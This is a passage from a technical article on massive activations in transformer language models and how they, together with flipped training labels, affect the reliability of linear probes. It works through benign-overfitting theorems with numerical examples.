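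Sun and colleagues tested what the extreme values do by changing them only in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation run normally. Setting LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations to zero made its perplexity overflow to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 sequences did almost no harm, with perplexity still at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

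The comparison with the average shows that the model depends on the constant part of these values but makes no measurable use of their variation from text to text. Zeroing alone could not distinguish between the two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the values act as fixed biases, like the constant term in a linear equation.

Massive activations are constant only relative to their own size, however. The largest value in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 5.5% of the mean. For more typical values, Sun and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6. Variation that makes little difference to the model may still be hundreds of times larger than any other variation in a probe's training data.

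### How the values arise and why they last

Massive activations develop during training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) followed nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found no massive activations at the start. By the end, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model, 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times in the largest. The ratios were highest in the middle layers, where they were generally still rising when training stopped. In the first and last few layers, they peaked early and then declined.

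Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced how massive activations arise in a trained model, Qwen3-4B. The activations appear at the first token in layer 7, as follows.

1. Before the feed-forward computation, a step called RMSNorm divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division gives every token's vector the same length, so any difference in length afterwards must come from the weights. In layer 7, the first token has much of its size in coordinates with large weights, and its vector comes out much longer than the others.
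2. The feed-forward computation amplifies this vector again and puts most of the result into a few coordinates. The first token's activations become hundreds of times larger than they were one layer earlier.
3. The residual connection adds this output to the stream, and the sum passes to every later layer. The values persist unless some later layer subtracts them.

Shi and colleagues report a single layer of this kind in models of several sizes and families. They also examine the two components separately, and identify the feed-forward computation as the main source and RMSNorm as a control on its scale.

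Qwen3-4B's inputs have no dedicated start marker, so the first token is an ordinary word that differs between texts. Yet after layer 7, the vectors for these words point in almost the same direction, because the extreme coordinates outweigh whatever information about the word the vectors still contain.

Step 3 does not explain why the extreme values persist, since every later layer could in principle subtract them. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing how strongly each layer's weight matrices respond to a coordinate with how strongly they write to it. A matrix scores 0.5 if it treats a coordinate like the average one, and its score approaches 1 as its response to that coordinate vanishes. For the matrices that produce attention's value vectors (the content that attention copies between tokens), the median score of the massive coordinates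 was 0.70 to 0.78 across four models. The matrices that write back to the stream scored 0.49 to 0.51. Later layers thus continue to write to the massive coordinates but respond to them only weakly, so they have little information with which to correct the extreme values.

The response is much weaker than average but well above zero, since a score of 0.75 means by definition that the matrix gives the coordinate a third of the average squared weight. The scores also take each coordinate's highest value over all layers, so they describe the layer that responds least. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a much looser rule for massive coordinates than Sun and colleagues, counting any that ever exceeded five times the median rather than about 1,000 times, but they report similar results with other thresholds.

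They dispute the view that feed-forward layers alone are responsible. During training, the weak response developed before the feed-forward amplification. They also trained three versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model whose value or feed-forward input matrices could not become insensitive to any direction. Massive activations still appeared, and the weak response shifted to other matrices.

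A probe can put a large weight on a massive coordinate, even though the model's own matrices give that coordinate less weight than usual. If a probe recovers a label from variation in the extreme values, the direction it finds may therefore have little effect on the model's output.

### Artefact or function

The main proposed function of massive activations involves attention, which updates each token with a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. The weights come from a softmax, so they must add up to one even when no earlier token is useful. Sun and colleagues found that, once massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them, which researchers call attention sinks. The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it, and full stops are convenient because they carry little meaning that could be lost.

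If the softmax creates the need, a different attention design might remove it. Sun and colleagues added learned constants to attention as extra keys and values, and models trained this way did not develop massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reviews other attempts. Clipped and gated attention shrank the outliers enough to allow storage in few bits. Adding one to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one, removed the attention sink but left the massive activations in place. The two phenomena are therefore separable, and anyone who trains a probe on a model with an altered softmax has to measure its extreme values because they can still occur.

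Vemula's own experiment tested a different explanation, that massive activations arise because the residual stream must serve both as working memory and as the place that holds the answer. He trained models with two streams. Layers could write to and erase from a scratch stream, but could only add to a protected stream, from which the model made its predictions. The comparison models were an ordinary transformer and one with QK-normalisation, which normalises the vectors that determine attention weights. At 290 million parameters, the results were:

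| Stream used for predictions | Largest coordinate's average size, relative to the median coordinate | Its size at the first token, relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| With QK-normalisation | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier formed in the protected stream too, and the stronger penalty concentrated it further on the first token. The result was similar in the models with 160 million parameters. Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function, because the model rebuilds them wherever it reads out its answer.

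The evidence is weaker than that. In the ordinary transformer, the largest coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension by the definitions used here. The protected stream also receives transformed copies of the scratch stream, and the transformation initially copies that stream unchanged. Coordinate 22 dominated both streams, so the outlier may have passed from one to the other. QK-normalisation reduced the outlier without worsening prediction quality, which suggests that at least its size is an artefact.

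Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations have a function unrelated to attention, which is to keep small disturbances from changing which neurons are active. Many neurons switch on or off when a weighted sum of their inputs crosses a threshold, and one very large input can keep that sum far from the threshold. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, and the share of predictions that survived a deliberate attack fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing six random activations left both figures almost unchanged.

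Since accuracy halved, the loss of robustness may only reflect general damage to the model. The accompanying theorem also assumes that every neuron's weight on the massive coordinate exceeds some minimum, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that feed-forward layers respond less to such coordinates than to others.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a trained model depends on its massive activations with whether its architecture requires them. A trained model can depend on them completely even if the same architecture, trained with explicit constants, would never have needed them. The zeroing tests are strong evidence of dependence, and the altered designs are fairly strong evidence that the dependence is avoidable. Both sides agree on what matters in practice for a probe on an existing model, which is that the model has these values and they are almost independent of the text.

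### Two very different sets of effective ranks

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how many principal components explain a given share of the variance of the activations. They ran whole English sentences through each model and kept the activations of nouns, verbs and adjectives, using the last token of any word the tokeniser split. They also trained ridge-penalised linear probes to predict each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense.

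| Model | Dimensions | First layer, 90% of variance | Middle layer, 50% | Middle layer, 90% | Final layer, 90% | Probe accuracy, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1 | 1,925 | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 1 | 452 | 95.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 8 | 794 | 611 | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 | 97.4% |
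| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 | 95.9% |

In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, a single direction held at least 90% of the variance. In Llama and OLMo-2, it took more than 2,000 directions to reach 90%. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen also had very large activations in those layers, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest activations in Llama and OLMo-2 were only 30 to 40 and occurred in the final layers.

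The probes worked about equally well in all six models. This is direct evidence that a low effective rank doesn't necessarily stop a probe from learning, but the conditions were favourable. The dataset had 54,816 words, far more than the number of dimensions in any of the models, the ridge penalty was small, and the researchers did not flip any labels. The result is little evidence of how a probe would perform with 200 examples and some wrong labels.

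Why would one extreme value make the rank collapse? Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give an argument in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), which Fahradyan and colleagues summarise: one token's vector becomes so much longer than the others that it creates a dominant singular value in the matrix of activations. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a text has T tokens, one with a vector of length M and the rest with vectors of length m. The squared singular values sum to M² + (T − 1)m². The largest of them is at least M², because the direction of the long vector alone accounts for that much. The top direction's share is therefore at least

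M² / (M² + (T − 1)m²).

With M = 2,500, m = 32 and T = 100, this share is 98.4%. The other 99 tokens may vary in thousands of directions, but together they contribute under 2% of the total.

Other measurements seem to contradict those for Llama. Chakraborty and colleagues used all tokens of their prompts rather than selected words, and found that the entropy-based effective rank and the participation ratio both fell to their lower bound in the middle layers of all eight models they tested, including LLaMA-3B, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B. At this bound, one direction holds essentially all the variance.

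The choice of tokens probably explains the difference. Llama's tokeniser normally puts a start marker before the text, and the massive activations occur at this marker, which is included in data from all tokens but not in data from selected words. The tokenisers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no marker by default, so a sentence's first word can occupy the first position and its extreme value can enter Li and Subramani's data. Very few such words would be enough. If Qwen2.5-1.5B's other coordinates had a standard deviation of 2, a value of 8,000 at one word in a thousand would account for 91% of the variance. Neither paper tests this explanation by removing first-position tokens and measuring again.

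The models also differ. OLMo-2 uses QK-normalisation, the change that shrank the outliers in Vemula's models, and this may be why its middle layers did not collapse.

Chakraborty and colleagues also report a much milder concentration of variance in the final layer, where massive activations have mostly faded. After centring, the highest-variance coordinate held about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across the eight models, and the top five coordinates held about 19%. Because these figures come from the final layer, they are compatible with the collapse they report in the middle layers.

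Even 9% is a large share for a theorem that assumes nearly equal variances. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is at least the variance of any single coordinate, so if one coordinate holds 9% of the total variance, the first effective rank is at most about 11. It could be well below 11, since a dominant direction may be spread over many coordinates.

Rare extreme values also make effective rank hard to estimate from few texts. When Chakraborty and colleagues ranked their models by participation ratio, the rankings from 100 and 1,000 prompts agreed closely, but the ranking from 10 prompts had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ranking from 1,000. They don't attribute the 10-prompt result to massive activations, but a sample with only a few extreme rows would behave this way.

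### What reaches the probe

What matters for a probe is the covariance of its own training set, which may look nothing like the published figures for the same layer. Suppose a coordinate equals a in a share f of the rows and zero in the rest. Its mean is fa. After centring, its value is (1 − f)a in the extreme rows and −fa in the others, so its variance is

f(1 − f)a².

When f = 1, every row has the same value, so centring subtracts it and the variance is zero. When f = 0.01, centring barely changes the extreme rows. With a = 2,500, they move from 2,500 to 2,475, the other rows move from 0 to −25, and the variance is 61,875.

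The table applies this to five kinds of dataset, each with 4,096 dimensions. The other 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5 at each token, so their total variance is about 1,024.

| Dataset | Mean of the extreme coordinate | Its variance | Its share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tokens, none with a massive activation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02% |
| Last tokens, all with exactly 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0% |
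| Last tokens, all near 2,500 with a 5.5% spread | 2,500 | 18,906 | 95% |
| All tokens of 100-token texts, one extreme token each | 25 | 61,875 | 98% |
| Averages over each text, half with 50 tokens and half with 200 | 31 | about 352 | 26% to 96% |

Published evidence of a collapsed rank doesn't apply to a dataset of last tokens without massive activations unless the researchers measured the same tokens. In a dataset of one-sentence texts run through LLaMA-2-7B, every row may carry an extreme value. Centring removes the average of these values but not their spread. If that spread is 5.5%, as Sun and colleagues found for the model's largest value, the coordinate with the extreme values still holds most of the variance.

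The worst case for last tokens is f = 0.5, where the variance f(1 − f)a² is largest. This happens, for example, when half the texts have one sentence and the other half have several. If one class also contains more one-sentence texts than the other, the coordinate predicts the label through the punctuation, regardless of what the label means.

A probe that scores every token will usually have a small share of extreme rows in its training data. A random sample of 200 tokens from 100-token texts contains two such rows on average, but has a 13% chance of containing none. Two researchers sampling the same model and texts in this way could therefore measure participation ratios of about 1 and about 190. (With 200 rows, no effective rank can exceed 199 after centring.) The coordinate with the massive activations has a kurtosis of about 98, against 3 for a Gaussian, so theorems that assume limits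 on the data's moments may also fail here.

Two extreme rows can reduce a mean-difference probe to near-chance accuracy. Suppose each class has 100 correctly labeled examples and the class means are 2 apart along ordinary coordinates. Without extreme rows, the probe classifies about 79% of new tokens correctly. About half the time, both extreme rows fall in the same class and shift its mean by 50 in the extreme coordinate. The probe then gives that coordinate a weight of 50, which amplifies its small, meaningless variation at ordinary tokens. Accuracy on those tokens drops to about 53%, even with the best possible threshold. Removing the two rows before fitting restores the accuracy. Scaling each vector to unit length would also limit their influence, since an extreme row could then contribute no more than any other.

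Mean-pooling over a text divides the extreme value by the number of tokens but adds the result to every example. One value of 2,500 contributes 50 to the mean of a 50-token text and 12.5 to the mean of a 200-token text. If all texts have the same length, this contribution is nearly constant and centring removes it. If lengths vary, the coordinate becomes a measure of text length. Its share of the variance then depends on how much averaging cancels variation in the other coordinates. The table's lower figure, 26%, assumes no cancellation, and its upper figure, 96%, assumes that tokens vary independently.

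A start marker shows this most clearly. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token's activation cannot depend on later tokens, so an identical marker has the same vector in every text. This vector contains no information about the content, but after averaging, the size of its contribution reveals the number of tokens. A probe for any label that correlates with length, such as whether an answer is detailed, could use this length signal. Leaving the marker out of the average removes its signal completely, but in models like LLaMA-2-7B and Mixtral, extreme values at full stops and common words would remain.

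## A max-margin theorem for flipped labels, tested on one dominant dimension

A probe's training set can spread its variance over thousands of dimensions or have almost all of it in one. Hashimoto and colleagues prove one of the most general theorems about how this affects probes that fit the wrong labels in their training data. The theorem covers the max-margin classifier, which an unpenalised logistic probe approaches over long training. It allows dimensions to have unequal variances, but its guarantee weakens as one dimension comes to dominate the total variance.

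### What earlier theorems assumed

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) allows flipped labels but requires nearly equal variances. As Hashimoto and colleagues restate it, the theorem requires the total variance tr(Σ) to grow in proportion to p, the largest variance ‖Σ‖ to stay below a constant, and p to be at least of order n² log n. The classifier then disagrees with a new noisy label with probability at most η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p), where c is a constant.

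Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, allowed unequal variances but not flipped labels. They argue that a classifier can still overfit when the labels are clean. If two clouds overlap, even the best rule gets some points wrong, and a classifier that separates the training set perfectly has to fit those points too. Flipped labels are a harder test because they can occur on typical examples far from the boundary.

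Unequal variances can even help. In one of the paper's examples, the k-th largest variance is k^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. If α is above 1/2 and the number of training examples is fixed, the class difference needed for near-zero error does not depend on the dimension, because most directions contribute little noise. But no direction dominates in this example. With p = 4,096 and α = 1/2, the largest variance is only 0.8% of the total.

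*Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) covers Gaussian data with either unequal variances and clean labels or equal variances and flipped labels. Its result for flipped labels, like Chatterji and Long's, applies only when the classes are fairly close together, with ‖μ‖² at most of order p/n.

Hashimoto and colleagues combine flipped labels with unequal variances and drop this upper limit on the class difference. They write the within-class deviation as z = gWξ. The entries of ξ are independent with variance 1, the matrix W mixes them to produce the covariance Σ, and g is a random scale that multiplies every coordinate of an example's deviation by the same amount. They assume only that the entries of ξ have slightly more than two finite moments, so the tails can be much heavier than a Gaussian's.

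The table gives the dimension each theorem requires in the isotropic case, leaving out constants and the conditions on μ. "Sub-Gaussian" means the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

| Theorem | Labels | Variances | Distribution | Dimension needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Long | Flipped | Nearly equal | Sub-Gaussian | n² log n |
| Cao and colleagues | Clean | Unequal | Sub-Gaussian | n² |
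| Wang and Thrampoulidis | Clean | Unequal | Gaussian | n log n |
| Wang and Thrampoulidis | Flipped | Equal | Gaussian | n log n |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Flipped | Unequal | Sub-Gaussian | n² |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Flipped | Unequal | Four bounded moments | n³ |

### Why memorising a wrong label can do little harm

The proofs rely on near-orthogonality, which means that the deviations z of different examples are almost at right angles. Suppose first that all 4,096 variances in the running example equal 1. The dot product of a deviation with itself is then about 4,096, while its dot product with another example's deviation is typically about 64 in size, so the cosine between the two is typically about 1/64 in size.

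*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) explains the consequence with a simple classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label. With 180 correct labels and 20 wrong ones, this sum is 160μ plus the sum of the terms y_i z_i.

When μ has length 4, the term 160μ moves the output for a mislabelled training example towards the true class by 160 × 16 = 2,560. The example's own deviation moves it towards the wrong label by 4,096, so the classifier reproduces about nine in ten of its wrong labels. For a new example, the same term again contributes 2,560 towards the true class, but each memorised deviation contributes only about 64, with a random sign, so all 200 together add noise of about 900. The classifier therefore gets about 1% of new examples wrong, measured against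 their true labels.

The max-margin classifier has to fit all 20 wrong labels. Frei and colleagues prove that if the examples are close enough to orthogonal and similar in length, this classifier is also a sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and a positive weight, and the weights are nearly equal. It then behaves much like the plain sum.

Hashimoto and colleagues turn the idea into a bound on the error in four steps.

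1. They divide each deviation by its length and show that the matrix of cosines between deviations is close to the identity. Dividing out the lengths lets examples differ in size, which earlier proofs did not allow.
2. They show that the max-margin classifier equals the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Least squares puts every example exactly on the margin, whereas max-margin also lets examples lie beyond it. The two agree if the i-th entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, multiplied by the label y_i, is positive for every example. Near-orthogonality ensures this and gives an explicit formula, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
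3. They use the formula to calculate (w·μ)/‖w‖, the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary. This is manageable because XXᵀ differs from the corresponding matrix of deviations only by a few terms that involve μ.
4. They bound the probability that a new deviation is large enough to cross the boundary. By Markov's inequality this probability is at most half of wᵀΣw/(w·μ)². They then replace wᵀΣw with the larger quantity ‖Σ‖‖w‖².

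With equal variances and ‖μ‖ = 4, the formula in step 2 gives each mislabelled example about 2.1 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. The resulting probe misclassifies about 3.4% of new examples. With clean training labels the error would be about 0.5%, so memorising 20 wrong labels raises the error by roughly three percentage points.

The flipped labels affect the probe's direction more than its accuracy. Its weight vector w makes an angle of about 63 degrees with μ. If the classes were five times as far apart, the minimum-norm least-squares probe would make almost no errors, but the angle would grow to about 74 degrees. Wrong labels on well-separated classes are harder to fit, so the probe relies more on the memorised deviations. Hashimoto and colleagues derive the same pattern for an idealised case in which all deviations are at right angles to each other and to μ. As the classes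 move apart, the mislabelled examples together come to carry as much weight as the correct ones, and w turns further away from μ. So even when overfitting is benign for prediction, high accuracy is weak evidence that the probe's direction matches the difference between the classes.

### The bound in the running example

For examples of similar length (g = 1), the theorem bounds the probability that the classifier disagrees with a new noisy label by

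η + c‖Σ‖/(1 − 2η)² × [ηn/tr(Σ) + 1/‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴)],

where c is an unspecified constant. The part after the first η is the bound on the excess error, and each term in the brackets stands for a different source of it:

- ηn/tr(Σ) is the cost of memorising wrong labels.
- 1/‖μ‖² reflects the overlap between the classes, which would cause errors even if the probe knew μ exactly.
- tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖⁴) is the cost of estimating μ from only n examples.

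Moving the classes further apart shrinks the last two terms but does not change the term for memorising the wrong labels. Multiplied by ‖Σ‖, that term is ‖Σ‖ηn/tr(Σ), the expected number of wrong labels divided by the first effective rank. The running example has 20 wrong labels, so the bound is useful only if the first effective rank is well above 20, however far apart the classes are.

The table shows this for three versions of the example, which differ only in the dominant dimension's share of the variance. It also gives the ratio ‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ), which the theorem uses to control near-orthogonality, and the root-mean-square cosine between two deviations with Gaussian coordinates.

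| Share of variance in one dimension | First effective rank | ‖Σ‖ηn/tr(Σ) | ‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ) | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (all equal) | 4,096 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 9% | 11.1 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The typical cosine is close to the ratio when variances are fairly even. It falls below the ratio in the last row because the lengths of the deviations vary widely across examples.

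A bound on a probability is uninformative once it exceeds 1. Ignoring constants, the memorising term with 20 wrong labels reaches 1 when a single dimension holds 5% of the variance. In the final layers that Chakraborty and colleagues measured, the largest coordinate held 1% to 17% of the variance, so the term would range from 0.2 to 3.4.

The table's cosines explain why the guarantee disappears. With equal variances, a memorised deviation contributes about 64 times as much to the output at its own example as at another. When one dimension holds 90% of the variance, the product of two different deviations is typically nearly as large as that of a deviation with itself, so in a plain sum each memorised mistake would disturb almost every other prediction.

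The theorem also sets a minimum class difference, which depends on the direction of μ. Ignoring constants, ‖μ‖² must be at least √(μᵀΣμ)/η. If μ lies entirely in the ordinary coordinates of the running example, ‖μ‖ must be at least 10. If it lies along the dominant dimension, where the noise is 192 times larger, the minimum is about 1,920.

### Too many examples for the theorem

The theorem would not cover the running example even if all variances were equal. For sub-Gaussian data, its near-orthogonality condition requires tr(Σ) to be at least of order n‖Σ‖_F and n^(3/2)‖Σ‖. With equal variances, this means that p must be at least of order n². If p = 4,096 and every constant is set to 1, the condition allows at most 64 examples, and the running example has 200. If the data have only four bounded moments, p must be at least of order n³, which lowers the limit to 16 examples. With only three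 bounded moments, the limit is about nine.

A dominant dimension lowers these limits further. In the sub-Gaussian case, the theorem allows about five examples if one dimension accounts for 9% of the variance, and only one if it accounts for 90%.

The theorem's actual constants are much less favourable. At η = 0.1 it also requires more than 25,000 examples, partly so that the share of wrong labels in the sample is close to η. Even ignoring the remaining constants, p would then have to exceed 600 million. The theorem describes what happens as n and p grow together, and no current model has a residual stream wide enough to meet its conditions.

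Wang and Thrampoulidis's result for flipped labels allows more examples because it uses special properties of isotropic Gaussian data. It requires p of order n log n, which for p = 4,096 permits about 630 examples if constants are ignored. The equal-variance version of the running example, with n = 200 and ‖μ‖ = 4, falls within that range. The limit of 64 is therefore what Hashimoto and colleagues can prove for a wide class of distributions, and a probe need not get worse beyond it.

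Having too many examples for the dimension can still do harm. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied isotropic Gaussian classes when the dimension p is a fixed multiple of the number of examples n. They proved that a max-margin classifier fitted to flipped labels keeps some excess error however large n becomes. This excess error goes to zero if the labels are clean, or if training stops before the classifier has fitted the flipped ones. All variances are equal, so anisotropy does not cause the remaining error.

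The guaranteed excess error is proportional to (ηn/p) exp(−c₃p/(ηn)), where c₃ is another unspecified constant, so it shrinks very quickly as p/n grows. In the running example p/n is about 20, and the guaranteed excess may be far too small to notice. Wen and colleagues ran simulations with 40% of the labels flipped and found clear damage when p was only slightly larger than n.

### Tails, mixtures and systematic mistakes

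Four more assumptions are worth checking against real activations. They concern extreme values, independence between coordinates, the number of clusters and the pattern of wrong labels.

The theorem assumes a common bound K on a moment of every entry of ξ, so one extreme coordinate is enough to raise K. When the fourth moment is used, K bounds the kurtosis. We calculated earlier that a coordinate with massive activations at 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 98. This is finite, so it doesn't strictly violate the assumption, but it weakens the guarantee. In the lemma that Hashimoto and colleagues use to establish near-orthogonality, raising K from a Gaussian's 3 to 98 increases a constant from about 33 to 124, and the lemma then needs about 14 times as many dimensions.

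Independence is harder to satisfy. The matrix W allows activations to be correlated, but they must be a linear mixture of independent variables. Massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B do not fit this requirement well. Coordinates 1415 and 2533 take extreme values at the same tokens, so even after a linear transformation removes their correlation, the two resulting variables will tend to be far from their averages at the same time. The random scale g cannot account for this, because it enlarges every coordinate of an example, while massive activations occur in only a few.

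The mixture model also assumes one cluster per class, with the same covariance in both. News headlines are likely to cluster by topic as well. If the topic accounts for 10% of each deviation's squared length, the deviations of two headlines on the same topic have a cosine of about 0.1, even if they are otherwise orthogonal. That is more than six times the typical cosine for isotropic data.

Frei and colleagues prove that max-margin classifiers can overfit benignly with more than two clusters. Each cluster has its own mean, and all its examples share the same true label before random flips. The cluster means must be long and nearly orthogonal, and the variances within a cluster must be nearly equal. In one of their settings, the number of examples grows like p^(1/5) and the number of clusters like p^0.05. For p = 4,096, ignoring constants, this is about five examples and fewer than two clusters,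 so the result gives no guarantee for a real probe.

The most important assumption may be that label flips are independent of the activations. Suppose that 40 of the 200 training texts are on one topic, half of them positive, and that annotators mislabel all 20 of those positive texts as negative. The noise rate is still 0.1. Let the topic add a common vector with a squared length of 205, about 5% of the total, in the equal-variance example with ‖μ‖ = 4. The plain sum of labelled examples then contains the topic vector 40 times with a negative sign. For a new positive text on the topic, the class difference adds 2,560 to the output but the topic subtracts 8,200, so the classifier will get nearly all such texts wrong.

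Because systematically mislabelled examples point in a common direction, their effects add up even when the dimension is larger, whereas random flips would mostly cancel out across the topic. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against predictable annotation errors, even if the activations are perfectly isotropic.

### When the conditions fail but the probe works

These conditions are sufficient for benign overfitting, but the theorem doesn't imply that a probe fails without them. In simulations with isotropic Gaussian data and 10% noise, Hashimoto and colleagues set p = n^1.2 and ‖μ‖ = n^0.2. Neither their theorem nor Wang and Thrampoulidis's covers this setting, yet the test error still approached the noise rate. In another simulation, with p = n^1.8, overfitting was benign even when the coordinates had barely more than 2.1 finite moments.

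A dominant dimension can also be harmless. In the running example with 90% of the variance in one dimension, suppose μ has length 4 and lies entirely in the ordinary coordinates, so the dominant dimension is pure noise. We assume Gaussian noise and fit the minimum-norm least-squares probe, which for these numbers is usually the same as the max-margin probe.

| | All variances equal | One dimension with 90% |
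|---|---|---|
| Bound on excess error, before the constant c | 0.23 | about 50,000 |
| Error of the probe on true labels | about 3.4% | about 3.9% |
| Error of the plain sum on true labels | about 1% | about 50% |

The bound grows by a factor of more than 200,000, but the probe's error rises by only half a percentage point. The gap arises because step 4 of the proof replaces wᵀΣw with ‖Σ‖‖w‖², which amounts to assuming that the probe puts all its weight on the noisiest dimension. Under that assumption, noise would change this probe's output by about 37, but it actually changes it by 0.20.

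The probe gives the dominant dimension very little weight because that dimension is nearly uncorrelated with the 200 training labels, correct or flipped. A typical change of 192 in that dimension changes the output by about 0.05, much less than the 0.35 by which the class difference shifts it in each direction.

Cao and colleagues avoid the wasteful step by working with the explicit formula for w, but their theorem still requires ‖Σ‖ to be small compared with the total variance. Later theorems relax this condition by treating the largest eigenvalues separately.

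The outcome could be different if the dominant dimension carried the label. Frei and colleagues studied this case with some labels flipped, taking the true label to be the sign of the highest-variance coordinate. Their bound on the excess error shrinks as that coordinate's variance grows relative to the rest, but their conditions also require nearly orthogonal data, which becomes harder to satisfy as the variance grows. They show that the bound can be small and the conditions still hold if the coordinate's variance is p^ρ, with ρ between 1/2 and 1, and all other variances are 1. For p = 4,096, this range is 64 to 4,096, far below the variance of 36,855 in the running example's dominant dimension. At a variance of 512, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, the conditions allow about eight examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

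In this label-carrying case, the max-margin and least-squares solutions are also no longer equal for the running example. Least squares forces every output to be exactly +1 or −1, so it would have to reduce the outputs of correctly labelled examples with very large values in the dominant coordinate. More than a tenth of the correctly labelled examples would get a weight of the wrong sign. The max-margin classifier can leave such examples beyond the margin, so the explicit formula no longer describes it.

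The results in the table depend heavily on the fitting method. The plain sum beats the least-squares probe when all variances are equal, because it doesn't fit every wrong label, but its accuracy falls to chance when one noisy dimension dominates. The mean-difference probe failed for the same reason when its outlier coordinate was pure noise. The least-squares probe, fitted to the same 200 examples with the same 20 wrong labels, still classifies about 96% of new cases correctly.

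## Theorems that allow a few dominant directions

In the running example, a least-squares probe lost only half a percentage point of accuracy when one noisy dimension grew to hold 90% of the variance, even though the max-margin bound became useless. An earlier theorem about squared error, by Bartlett and colleagues, helps explain why the loss was so small. They set aside the largest variances and ask whether the remaining small ones can absorb the label noise.

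### What a dominant direction costs

The theorem covers the minimum-norm least-squares solution. It assumes that the labels are y = θ*·x plus noise of variance σ², and that the data have mean zero and become independent sub-Gaussian coordinates after a rotation. Taken over the tail, meaning the directions left after the k largest eigenvalues, the first and second effective ranks become

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

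The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is an unspecified constant. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the squared error on new examples. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this is a lower limit as well as an upper one. If k* is not small compared with n, or R_{k*} is not large compared with n, overfitting must do harm.

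In the running example, r_0 is 1.11, far below n = 200, but r_1 and R_1 are both 4,095, about 20 times n. So with b = 1, k* is 1, and the sum in brackets is 1/200 + 200/4,095, or about 0.054. If all variances were equal, the sum would be about 0.049.

The dominant dimension does little harm because it can fit only a small part of the label noise. The 200 label errors form a vector with 200 entries. The dominant dimension has one value per example, and it can fit only the part of the error vector that lies along those values, which is on average 1/200 of its squared length. The tail has to fit the rest, and spreads it over 4,095 directions. The dominant dimension stops whole activation vectors from being nearly orthogonal, but their tails still are, so a new example has almost no overlap with the old ones in the tail.

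The table compares four spectra with p = 4,096 and n = 200, taking b = 1. The last column is a large-sample approximation for Gaussian data and has no unknown constants.

| Variances | Largest share | r_0 | k* | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.02% | 4,096 | 0 | 0 + 0.049 | 0.051 |
| One dimension with 90% | 90% | 1.11 | 1 | 0.005 + 0.049 | 0.056 |
| Twenty dimensions sharing 90% | 4.5% | 22 | 20 | 0.100 + 0.049 | 0.16 |
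| j-th variance proportional to j^(−0.8) | 4.6% | 22 | 21 | 0.105 + 0.172 | 0.18 |

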